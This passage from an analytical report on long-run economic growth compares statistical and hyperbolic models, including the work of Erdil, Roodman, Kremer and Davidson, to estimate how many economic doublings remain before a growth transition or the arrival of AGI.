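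Energy may impose a tighter limit. Karnofsky cites a calculation in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year and reaches the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years, or 82 doublings. Waste heat would become a problem much earlier. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* explains that it would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the source of the energy. At 2.3% a year, that is about 13 doublings. The article concludes that physical growth will end within a century or two at the latest.

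The exponential model gives a 45% chance that more than 13 doublings remain. This does not refute the model, because output can grow faster than energy use and some production could move off the planet. But the article also argues that efficiency cannot improve without limit, and if so, a constant energy supply could not support growth forever. Erdil's objection to the Pareto model therefore also applies, though less strongly, to the exponential model, which he prefers.

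These limits also mean that the industrial phase could end without a transition. Karnofsky lists three ways present growth could end: stagnation, explosive growth, and collapse. Both endings in Erdil's data were accelerations, so the survival formula doesn't account separately for stagnation or collapse. If either could come first, the chance of ever reaching a transition is below 100%, and the formula's later percentiles are too confident. The effect on the next two doublings is small unless one of those endings is close.

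### What the exponential model leaves out

The two past phases ended after similar numbers of doublings, 8.9 and 7.5. Hanson writes in his abstract that each growth phase multiplied output by "a factor of a few hundred", and a factor of 256 is eight doublings. The exponential model doesn't account for this similarity, because its formula uses only the total of 16.4 doublings and the number of phases. Phases of 0.4 and 16 doublings would have given the same forecast.

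A lognormal distribution can take the similarity into account. It assumes that the logarithms of phase lengths follow a bell curve with an unknown centre and an unknown spread, and both have to be estimated. The usual reference prior for this problem gives equal weight to every value of the centre and to every proportional range of the spread. The two observed phases then imply that the chance of a phase lasting more than *d* doublings is

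*P*(*D* > *d*) = ½ − (1/π) · arctan((ln *d* − 2.100) / 0.148).

The 2.100 is the average of the two logarithms and corresponds to a typical phase of 8.2 doublings. The 0.148 comes from the gap between the two logarithms. Setting *d* to 10 gives a 20% probability that a phase lasts more than 10 doublings, so under this model the present phase has already lasted longer than most would. Dividing the probabilities of longer phases by that 20% gives the forecast for the remaining doublings.

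The median is 2.8 further doublings, or 67 years at 3% growth. There is a 42% chance of a transition within two doublings and a 62% chance within five. But the 90th percentile is 75 doublings, even later than in the exponential model. With only two observations, we can't rule out that phases vary enormously in length and that 8.9 and 7.5 were close by luck. If so, the current phase, which has already outlasted both, could go on for a very long time.

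Erdil reports modeling phase lengths with a gamma distribution, which can also represent clustering. He found it "somewhat more pessimistic" than the exponential, though the difference was not pronounced. This result is hard to reproduce. A rough numerical calculation with the gamma distribution's own Jeffreys prior gives a median of only slightly more than one doubling, so his version probably used a different prior or an approximation.

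### How the inputs change the answer

The table shows how the median number of remaining doublings changes if we lower the count of elapsed doublings, shorten the foraging phase, or add Hanson's 16 doublings of brain growth as a third completed phase. The Pareto column does not impose a physical limit.

| Inputs | Exponential | Pareto | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phases of 8.9 and 7.5, ten elapsed | 10.9 | 175 | 2.8 |
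| Seven elapsed instead of ten | 9.7 | 111 | 1.7 |
| Brain growth added as a phase of 16 | 11.0 | 125 | 4.6 |
| Foraging lasted 2 doublings, not 8.9 | 8.1 | 103 | 34 |

Adding brain growth barely changes the exponential model. It contributes one more ending and 16 more doublings, so the average rate of endings falls only from 7.6% to 7.1% per doubling.

The lognormal model is much more sensitive to the estimated lengths of the past phases. Its short forecast depends on the two phases having lasted a similar number of doublings, 8.9 and 7.5. If foraging began with our own species and lasted only two doublings, the lognormal median rises from three doublings to 34. The same correction lowers the exponential model's median, because the two endings are then spread over fewer doublings. A single revision to Stone Age population figures would therefore move the two forecasts in opposite directions.

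With only two observations, the choice of prior also matters. Treating every rate as equally likely changes the exponent in the survival formula to 3 and lowers the median to 6.9. Treating every average phase length as equally likely changes the exponent to 1 and raises the median to 26. Either prior could seem neutral, yet the second median is almost four times the first. The Jeffreys prior gives the same result whether it is applied to the rate or the average length. This makes it more consistent, but it isn't evidence about growth phases. For the lognormal, applying the Jeffreys rule to the centre and spread together, instead of using the reference prior, cuts the median from 2.8 to 1.2.

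### Whether a long phase is nearly over

The length of the present phase may not mean that its end is near. In the exponential model, each doubling that passes without a transition adds 0.41 to the median number still to come. In the lognormal model, that median first falls and later rises as doublings pass without a transition.

| Elapsed doublings | Median remaining, exponential | Median remaining, lognormal |
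|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 9.7 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 11.8 | 6.1 |

The exponential column is an example of what Ord calls the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things with longer pasts to have longer futures. It arises here because λ is unknown, so a phase that keeps going is evidence that λ is low. If λ were known, the elapsed doublings would be irrelevant, just as a radioactive atom's age doesn't affect its chance of decaying. Ord's example is a sample of a radioactive isotope whose half-life you don't know. The longer the sample lasts, the longer you should expect it to continue, though nothing about it has changed. Likewise, the model implies only that observers are learning that phases may last longer than they thought, not that industrial growth is becoming more secure.

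Ord shows that this can happen even if things become more likely to fail as they age. If the risk rises in proportion to some power of age, and nobody knows how large it was to begin with, survival can be strong enough evidence of a low starting risk to outweigh the increase with age. The effect disappears when the risk rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life.

The lognormal column behaves differently because the model estimates a typical phase length. Up to about eight doublings, the expected remainder shrinks, mainly because the phase is getting closer to the point where the other two ended. Beyond eight, the remainder grows again, because the phase's survival suggests that it is unlike the other two or that phases vary more than two examples revealed. In the extreme case where phases did not vary at all, a third phase would have to end after the same number of doublings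 as the others, and one that lasted longer would be overdue. Hanson's sample dates of 1976 and 1996 are based on this reasoning.

Physicists have had a similar argument about how to predict the lifetime of anything from its age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that assumes you are unlikely to be observing something at a special moment in its existence. The chance that its future is at least *Y* times as long as its past is then 1/(1 + *Y*), so the median future equals the past. For ten elapsed doublings, this gives a median of ten more and a 17% chance of a transition within two. Erdil's exponential model gives a median of 10.9 and a 14% chance. His model uses two completed phases that Gott's rule would ignore, but they make very little difference to the first half of the distribution.

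Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, criticises Gott's rule for ignoring what people know about how long the thing in question usually lasts. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of reaching twice its present age. Six were over ten years old, and for each of them Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. He concludes that the rule suits only things with no identifiable time scale, and that a known time scale should be included in the prior.

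Gott's rule has a good record. Of the 44 plays running in New York when he published his paper, 42 had closed by 2016, and Ord reports that all 42 closed within the 95% range the rule had given. Caves had already objected to this kind of evidence on the grounds that the ranges are so wide that they are hard to miss. For ten elapsed doublings, the 95% range is 0.26 to 390 more doublings, and the upper end implies an economy far larger than one of today's world economies for every atom.

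We know roughly how long dogs live because we have observed many of them, but we have only two past growth phases to learn from. If eight doublings is a real time scale for growth phases, Caves's argument favours the lognormal model and a transition is fairly close. If it is a coincidence, the exponential model is better and the present phase could easily last for centuries. Hanson suggests that new ways of growing become possible at certain sizes of economy, but this does not settle the question, because those sizes need not be evenly spaced.

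A forecaster who finds both models equally credible after looking at the two past phases can combine them. The exponential gave the present phase a 39% chance of reaching ten doublings, and the lognormal gave it 20%. Since the phase has reached ten, the exponential now gets about two thirds of the weight and the lognormal one third. The combined forecast gives a 23% chance of a transition within two doublings and a median of 7.6 doublings. If eight doublings have elapsed, which is closer to what the newer output data show, the lognormal gets slightly more weight than the exponential. The chance of a transition within two doublings then rises to 41%, and the median falls to about three.

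## Models in which growth speeds up with size

In hyperbolic models, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, and the farming and industrial revolutions are parts of one long acceleration. Forecasts based on past growth phases instead assume that growth stays steady until a transition interrupts it. Because hyperbolic models have no single moment when a transition starts, a forecaster has to choose a growth rate that counts as one and count the doublings until growth reaches it. The best-known estimate implies about six doublings until growth reaches 30% a year. The projection usually quoted with that estimate reaches 30% in fewer than four, because it starts from a growth rate more than twice the actual one.

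### From an exponent to a number of doublings

The simplest version makes the growth rate *g* depend only on output:

*g* = *s* · *Y*^*B*

Here *Y* is GWP, *s* is a constant, and the exponent *B* measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If *B* is 0, the growth rate is constant. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles every time the economy doubles. Any positive *B* makes growth hyperbolic.

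For growth to become *m* times as fast, *Y*^*B* has to rise *m*-fold, so *Y* has to rise by a factor of *m*^(1/*B*). The number of doublings is therefore

*n* = log₂(*m*) / *B*.

The table gives the result for several exponents (own calculations).

| *B* | Doublings until growth is twice as fast | Doublings until growth is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
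| 0.65 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 |

Converting this into years gives an odd result. Each doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed proportion, so the lengths of all future doublings add up to a finite total, even though there are infinitely many of them. Output becomes infinite after

*T* = 1 / (*B* · *g*)

years, a date usually called the singularity. With *B* at 0.55, growth of 3% puts it about 60 years away, and growth of 7% puts it about 26 years away. The next table follows the first case, doubling by doubling (own calculations).

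| Doubling | Growth rate at its start | Length | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 19 years | 19 |
| 2nd | 4.4% | 13 years | 32 |
| 3rd | 6.4% | 9.0 years | 41 |
| 4th | 9.4% | 6.1 years | 47 |
| 5th | 13.8% | 4.2 years | 52 |
| 6th | 20.2% | 2.9 years | 54 |

After the sixth doubling, growth is just under 30% a year. Six doublings is close to the median of seven from Erdil's 10% shortcut, but these six take 54 years, about a third of the 160 years his seven take at steady growth.

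### Kremer's loop

The standard explanation for why a bigger economy should grow faster comes from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993), which is also the source of the population figures that De Long and Hanson used. The paper combines two old ideas. The first is Malthus's: when people earn more than they need to subsist, their numbers grow until income falls back again. Better technology therefore raises the population rather than income per person. The second is that each person has some small chance of inventing something useful, which everyone else can then use without using it up. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many inventions for everyone to use.

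Together these make a loop in which more people have more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. In Kremer's simplest model, technology's growth rate is proportional to population, and population's growth rate is proportional to technology's growth rate. If land accounts for a third of production, for example, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Population's growth rate is therefore proportional to population itself, so *B* is 1.

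The long record fits this quite well. Across 37 periods between one million BC and 1990, population growth was about 0.52 percentage points a year higher for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since many things have risen over the same million years. Kremer's second test avoids that problem by comparing regions that had no contact with one another. Regions with more land, and so more people at the start, later had faster technological change.

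Kremer also answers the objection that China and India industrialized late despite their large populations. Ideas spread between countries, so a country's technology depends on the world's population rather than its own. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) because it makes better use of inventions from everywhere. Kremer accepts that people in some countries invent far more than people in others because of their income or institutions. These differences can hide the effect of population in comparisons between countries, even though it remains visible in world history. This reply defends the theory for the world as a whole, but it does not explain why the Industrial Revolution happened where and when it did.

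### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Extra output has since stopped bringing extra people, and Kremer's fuller model shows how this could happen. Population can only grow so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, births no longer keep up and income per person starts to rise. As parents get richer, they have more surviving children at first, but then fewer, partly because their time is worth more and they spend more on educating each child.

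World fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Open Philanthropy. The best-known forecast that this slowdown proved wrong was made in 1960 by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. They fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, which was three weeks ago.

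Output growth has slowed less than population growth, partly because poor countries have been catching up with rich ones. But if the loop explains why growth accelerated in the past, its failure is a reason not to extrapolate that acceleration.

### Roodman's estimate

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), written at Open Philanthropy, is the most careful attempt to measure the acceleration. Roodman starts from the point that standard growth theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. In his example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation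 each input gains four units instead of one, going from two to six. With three times as much of every input, output rises ninefold, to 36. Output therefore doubles twice in the first generation and more than three times in the second.

Economists usually make such models produce steady growth by assuming that some input, typically technology, grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. Roodman finds this assumption implausible over thousands of years, because richer societies spend more on research.

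Roodman's data start in 10,000 BCE, with four million people living on $400 a year each, and end in 2019 with a GWP of $73.6 trillion, in 1990 dollars. Like Newberry, he leaves out De Long's fourfold allowance for new goods. His model adds random shocks to the basic equation, and each shock affects everything after it. In one simulated history a plague delays growth by centuries, and in another an early invention brings it forward. He ran 10,000 such histories from 10,000 BCE, and actual GWP mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles.

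His preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), and the median date of the singularity is 2047 (standard error eight years). He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than nearly certain, but it remained nearly certain. Starting from output in 2019, the chance that the singularity never comes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

The next table shows how the estimates change with the data. The last column is this report's own calculation.

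| Data | *B* | Median singularity | Doublings until growth is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 6.0 |
| From one million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 5.3 |
| From one million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 6.4 |
| Preferred, with early figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 | 6.8 |
| Preferred, with early figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 | 5.4 |

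The number of doublings stays between five and seven in every row. The last two rows suggest that errors in ancient figures matter little if they all run in the same direction. Roodman tested this by shifting all the early figures the same way, by up to a factor of 2.7 for the oldest. A mistake in a single century could affect the result more, because it would change the shape of the curve. The choice of what to measure matters far more. The same model fitted to population alone gives a median singularity date of 2175, presumably because birth rates have fallen.

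Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. Real inventions take time to spread, and the model leaves out natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that growth depletes, the simulated economy shot up and then collapsed. He takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it has appeared over the last two centuries and could surge or crash.

### Two centuries of misses

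Roodman tested the model's forecasts by fitting it only to the data before each date and comparing the result with what happened next. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts made from data up to 1700. GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those forecasts took into account the fast growth of the preceding decades. Since 1990, four results in a row have been lower than forecast. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random.

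The recent misses are serious because the date of the singularity depends directly on the present growth rate. The model calculates that rate from the level of GWP, without using GWP's actual recent growth. Davidson found that its median forecast for 2020 was 7% growth. The formula 1/(*B* · *g*) then gives 26 years, which accounts almost exactly for the 2047 date. At the actual growth rate of 3%, it gives 60 years.

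The mismatch also changes the number of doublings. When *B* is 0.55, growth takes 3.8 doublings to rise from 7% to 30%, but 6.0 to rise from 3% to 30% (own calculations). Davidson makes the same point with the 2% growth of the richest economies. On a logarithmic scale, 7% is about halfway from 2% to 24%, so the model treats half the acceleration as already complete. That half also takes longer than the rest, because early doublings are the slowest. When he forced the model to start from 2% in 2020, the median date for 30% growth moved from 2043 to about 2110 or later. Starting from 3.5%, the average for the previous two decades, moved it to about 2075.

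Six doublings is a better summary of this model than four, because it is more reasonable to start from the current growth rate of about 3% a year. On a smooth path from 2019 to a singularity in 2047, GWP would have completed 0.75 doublings by the end of 2026 and would now be growing at almost 9% a year. It has completed only about 0.27 (own calculations). The adjustments above could still go too far, since growth might return to the curve if the last few decades were just a run of bad luck. But that run has been long, and it has continued since Roodman wrote.

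Davidson has a more basic objection to using the model for AI forecasts. Its equation describes an economy in which more output leads to more people, and that stopped being true when birth rates fell. Advanced AI might restore this feedback loop by doing the work of inventors, but the model assumes the loop is already running, so a forecaster would have to estimate separately when such AI will arrive. He concludes that the model shows how dramatic an acceleration could be but is little help in predicting when one will start.

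### Transformative AI in 2037

In *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, Kokotajlo used the model to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. He used Cotra's definition of transformative AI, which requires software capable of causing a tenfold rise in growth. On that definition, gross world product (GWP) should more than double within four years of the software's arrival. Kokotajlo measured Roodman's graph with a ruler and found that GWP doubles between 2037 and 2040 on the median path, which puts transformative AI in about 2037. From the faster simulated paths, he estimated a 10% chance by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030.

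According to Open Philanthropy, the curve through Roodman's data reaches $500 trillion in 2037, compared with actual GWP of $73.6 trillion in 2019. That is 2.8 doublings. Kokotajlo's ruler gives about 2.3, because output on the median path is only about five times its 2019 level by 2037 (own calculations). Subtracting growth since 2019 from the larger figure leaves about 2.5 remaining doublings. At a steady 3% a year, these would take until the mid-2080s rather than 2037.

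Kokotajlo did not recommend using the result. He preferred forecasts based on the details of AI, and thought the model was useful mainly for countering the claim that transformative AI would be historically unprecedented. He also pointed out that the projected date of the singularity has kept getting later over recent decades. To correct for this, he suggested moving the median well past 2037 and widening the range on both sides. He argued that growth will probably stay slow, but that a period of faster growth than the model predicts could begin at any time, and transformative AI would then be imminent.

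### Christiano and Erdil on smooth growth

Christiano makes a simpler case for acceleration in the essay *Hyperbolic growth*. Using De Long's figures without the allowance for new goods, he lists how long each doubling of the economy has taken since the year 0: roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years. About half of history, measured in doublings instead of years, falls in periods of rapid acceleration, so he sees nothing exceptional about another one. He expects that after "a few doublings", or something like 20 to 80 years, the economy will be doubling every few years.

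A reader of Christiano's essay replied that growth had slowed over the latest doublings. World growth was around 6% in 1965 and about 3.5% three doublings later, and the reader could find no earlier run of three doublings without a rise in the underlying rate. With *B* at 0.55, growth should have risen from 6% to about 19% over those three doublings (own calculation). A slowdown of this length is hard to dismiss as noise, though Christiano had acknowledged it in the essay and still thought that acceleration would probably resume.

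In a 2022 discussion in the comments on his essay about growth phases, Erdil argued that Roodman's model fails in the way one would expect if growth came in phases. Its forecasts were too low while industry was taking off and too high once industrial growth had settled down. Such errors are autocorrelated, meaning that the sign of one helps to predict the sign of the next.

Christiano agreed that they were, but thought that a smooth model could allow for it. The quality of institutions and the difficulty of current technical problems both affect growth and change slowly, so a good or bad spell can last for generations. He also thought that Hanson's sum of exponentials avoided the problem mainly because it has eight free parameters, enough to fit almost any pattern in so little data. He guessed that Roodman's model would do better if both were refitted every hundred years and used to predict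 the next hundred, but nobody in the exchange ran this test. Erdil replied that a model with phases needs only five parameters: one for the typical number of doublings in a phase, two for how much faster each phase is than the last, one for yearly noise and one for the smoothness of transitions. Roodman's hyperbolic model has four, so by this count it is only slightly simpler.

Erdil found the British record harder to explain. Britain's output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, then by about 2% until the early 1900s, and sometimes by more than 3% later in the twentieth century. At 0.6% a year, output doubles in a little over a century, whereas farming societies typically needed more than a thousand years. Christiano asked whether the industrial transition had already begun by 1476. If it had, Britain took four centuries to reach full industrial speed, and if it hadn't, a farming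 economy was growing about ten times as fast as expected. Recovery from the plague explains some of the growth, but Christiano thought growth was still fast when measured from one population peak to the next.

Erdil had placed the transition between the early seventeenth century and the end of the Napoleonic Wars, partly because the trend in British income per person changes abruptly in the mid-seventeenth century. He later noticed that total output shows no such change, so the break in income per person may have been an effect of the English Civil War. He conceded that the British figures were evidence for a smoother model, such as a hyperbolic one, and that the picture was less clear than he had believed.

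He did not give up on phases, though. He wanted to know whether GWP might grow more than eightfold in the time its last doubling took, and he did not trust a hyperbolic model for this. The arithmetic partly supports his view, because the model's result changes too much between two published values of *B* to be a good guide to sudden jumps. With *B* at 0.55, a smooth hyperbola produces only 1.6 doublings in that time, so an eightfold rise would need an exceptional run of shocks, whereas with *B* at 1 it produces infinitely many doublings (own calculations).

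### Doubts about the ancient data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel reviews the population and archaeological data and finds very little support for the claim that growth was hyperbolic before the Industrial Revolution. Like Newberry, he distrusts the ancient figures. As far as he can tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel thinks a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. He also suspects that Kremer gives invention too large a role in early growth, since farmers could produce more just by clearing land and keeping more animals.

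The early acceleration in Kremer's population figures depends on the estimate for the year 1. Population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so it doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,140 years in the second. If the true figure for the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,040 years, which means growth slowed (own calculations). The published error range for that date is 75%, so an error of this size would not be unusual.

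Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Garfinkel tests whether the growth rate was proportional to size, as in Kremer's simple model, where the exponent *B* is 1. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes De Long's data in roughly these terms. But any *B* above zero eventually leads to a singularity, so evidence against 1 does not rule out Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel's regression on population up to 1700 put the exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes both steady and hyperbolic growth.

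Christiano replied that discarding the doubtful centuries removes only one piece of the evidence for acceleration. Growth was still much slower before farming than after it, and it clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. He added that three separate exponentials fit the centuries since 1500 very badly. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, considers the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. That seems fair, because the case for a positive *B* depends mostly on the difference between early farming and the modern world, and a few large jumps would produce that difference as well as a smooth curve would.

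### Productivity that grows by addition

The newest evidence suggests that within the modern period growth tends to slow as the economy gets bigger. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares two models of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Economists normally assume that productivity grows by a roughly constant percentage, while in the additive model it grows by a roughly constant amount.

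With its 1947 level set to 1, American productivity has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at the start, but only about 1.25% forty years later, when productivity had doubled. Jones and colleagues fitted two models to the years 1947 to 1983, one in which productivity grows by a constant amount each year (additive) and one in which it grows by a constant percentage. Projected to 2019, the additive model stayed close to the actual figures, while the percentage model ended up far too high. They also ran a formal comparison that started with 90% of the weight on the percentage model, and by 2022 nearly all the weight had moved to the additive model. The additive model also gave better ten-year forecasts for almost all of the 23 countries they examined.

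Output per hour does not slow down quite as much, because firms add capital as productivity rises. If capital keeps pace with productivity and accounts for a third of production, the same yearly increments would double American output per hour in about 70 years and double it again in about 110 more. At today's percentage rate, each doubling would take about 55 years (own calculations). World output can double faster because population is still growing and poorer countries are still catching up, but both sources of growth are shrinking. If a transition needs a certain number of doublings, additive growth would delay it more the higher that number is.

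In the hyperbolic equation, additive productivity with a constant workforce gives a *B* of about −2/3 (own calculation). Kremer considered a similar case, in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, and found that population growth would be proportional to roughly the 2/3 power of population, which is a *B* of +2/3 and not far from Roodman's 0.55. The signs differ because Kremer's population grows with output, so the number of inventors keeps rising. Additive productivity is therefore compatible with the long acceleration of the past, provided that higher output still led to a larger population. However, modern productivity growth has been somewhat weaker than Kremer's case implies, because the yearly increments have stayed the same even though far more people now do research.

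The increments have changed a few times. Jones and colleagues describe productivity at the technological frontier as growing in a straight line from 1650 to 1830, a steeper one from 1830 to 1930, and a still steeper one from 1930 until today. In the United States, the yearly increment more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950. Neither of their models predicted that change from the earlier data, and forecasts made before it were much too low for the 1950s. The forecast of long doublings under additive growth likewise holds only as long as the increment does not change again.

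## Measuring the distance by research effort and innovation

Two methods start from how hard people have tried to build AI, which past growth phases and fitted growth curves leave out. Davidson treats each year of AI research, or each increase in its scale, as an attempt that could have succeeded but did not. Hanson estimates how much more innovation the world can expect before its population shrinks, and asks whether AI will arrive in time. Davidson's central inputs imply a median of about eight economic doublings when counting researchers and sixteen when counting calendar years (own calculations). The innovation Hanson expects before the population shrinks is equivalent to about three doublings.

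### Seventy years of failed trials

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) considered someone who had been isolated since AI research began at a meeting in Dartmouth in 1956, and who had heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody had succeeded. Davidson asked what this person should have believed in 2021 about when the field would succeed. Success is defined here by capability, as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

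A trial is one opportunity for success, and in the simplest version each calendar year of research is a trial. All trials have the same unknown chance of succeeding. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 20%. But under the same rule, the researchers at Dartmouth would have had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If a trial were a month instead of a year, their chance within ten years would have been 99%.

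Davidson therefore replaces the initial 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, 1/*N*, chosen by judgement. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (*N* + *n*),

and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials works out at

*m* / (*N* + *n* − 1 + *m*).

The central value of *N* is 300. With 64 failures and 16 more years, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. For the ten years that now remain, the same inputs give 2.6% (own calculation).

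The failures lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expects a project to take centuries learns little from its first 64 years. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have thought from the outset that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

The estimate also falls more slowly when the forecaster holds the initial guess more firmly. Davidson measures this firmness in "virtual successes" and prefers a value of one, which the formulas above use. With one virtual success, a hundred failures lower an initial chance of 1/100 to 1/200, whereas with ten they lower it only to 1/110.

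### Where the 1/300 comes from

Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from the records of other ambitious projects. He listed eleven cases in which a scientific field achieved a major goal, and the median time was 75 years. Because the list included only successes, which would bias the estimate upward, he lowered it to a 25% chance within a century, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. A more optimistic reading, a 50% chance within 50 years, corresponds to 1/50. Famous mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Because technologies that transform work and society are very rare, he put the chance of AGI below 1/130 a year.

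He regards all these arguments as weak and accepts first-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/100, which give a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a shorter explanation, lists 4% as the first-trial probability, but that figure is the chance of AGI by 2036.

The starting date matters less. Even if people have tried to automate their work since 5000 BC, a year in the Bronze Age should count for less than a year today. One of Davidson's corrections weights each year by its percentage growth in gross world product, so each trial is a fixed amount of economic growth. This correction comes closest to counting doublings. With it, the years before 1956 add 220 failed trials, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.7%.

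### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort in a field that keeps growing. Davidson's second kind of trial is a 1% rise in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He bases it on a standard equation by the economist Charles Jones, in which technology *A* advances at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L* · *A*^φ.

*L* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. In the twentieth century the number of researchers rose exponentially while technology's growth rate stayed roughly constant, which implies that φ is below 1. Solving the equation shows that *A* is proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% rise in cumulative research therefore improves technology by the same percentage, however much research came before. If each of these improvements is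 equally likely to produce AGI, then each 1% rise in cumulative research is also equally likely to produce it.

Davidson set the new first-trial probability by assuming that the calendar-year estimate was right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. Such a field completes about 4.2 trials a year. AI papers had been increasing by about 11% a year, which corresponds to 10.5 trials a year. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half years in a field growing at the average rate (own calculations), and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

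The third kind of trial is a 1% rise in the most computing power anyone has used to train a single AI system. Davidson converted between computing power and research using an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, in which better algorithms cut the computing power required by a factor of 44 in seven years. Cumulative research doubled about once in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to five or six doublings of computing power.

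For the future, he considered two cases, in which the largest training run before the end of 2036 would cost $100 million or $100 billion. With a factor of five and a start in 1956, the chances are 7% and 13%, respectively.

The lower case is out of date. The four largest AI spenders plan to spend $720 billion in 2026, about seven thousand times the cost of that hypothetical training run and about seven times the cost of a $100 billion run. Yet a thousandfold increase in spending less than doubles the probability, because it adds only ten doublings of computing power to the roughly 59 that occurred between 1956 and 2020 (own calculation).

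Davidson also tried starting the count much later, at the computing power needed to run a human brain for two weeks, about 10²¹ operations. This assumes that nobody could have built and debugged AGI before that point. His colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of evolving animals performed 10⁴¹ operations in total. If there is an even chance of success by the time a training run matches that total, the two spending cases give 13% and 22% (own calculation). Davidson gave the late start half the weight, which brought his central estimate for computing power to 15%.

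Another anchor in the same analysis gives an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in its first thirty years, about 10²⁴ operations. At GPT-3's price per operation, this would cost roughly $15 million (own calculation). GPT-3 was the largest model when Davidson wrote. AI companies have almost certainly exceeded that amount of computation since, without building AGI by his definition. This is some, but not strong, evidence against the anchor, because it also gave an even chance that AGI would not exist by then.

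In 2021, Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He gave 30% of the initial weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weighted sum of the three trial estimates, 0.3 × (4% + 8% + 15%), is about 8%. He put the chance by 2100 at 20%. At 3% growth, the economy would double about 3.4 times between 2021 and 2100, for which the exponential model of growth phases gives 22% (own calculations). The two methods share hardly any data, so the close agreement is probably luck.

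### From research doublings to economic doublings

Because a researcher trial is a percentage rise, a fixed number of trials makes a doubling. Cumulative research doubles after about 70 rises of 1%. At Davidson's central inputs, someone in 1956 should have expected an even chance of AGI within about 18 doublings of cumulative research. At 11% growth a year, the field will have completed about 10.5 by the end of 2026. The chance of AGI within the next *x* research doublings is then

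*x* / (28.7 + *x*),

where 28.7 is the sum of those two numbers before rounding (own calculations).

The next step is to find how many research doublings fit into one economic doubling. If cumulative research grows at a rate *r* and GWP at a rate *g*, the number is

*k* = log(1 + *r*) / log(1 + *g*).

The table assumes 3% growth in GWP and applies different growth rates to AI research from now on (own calculations).

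| Annual growth of cumulative AI research | Research doublings per economic doubling | Chance of AGI in the next economic doubling | Median remaining economic doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, the same as GWP | 1.0 | 3% | 29 |
| 4.3%, Davidson's typical field | 1.4 | 5% | 20 |
| 11%, his central figure for AI | 3.5 | 11% | 8.1 |
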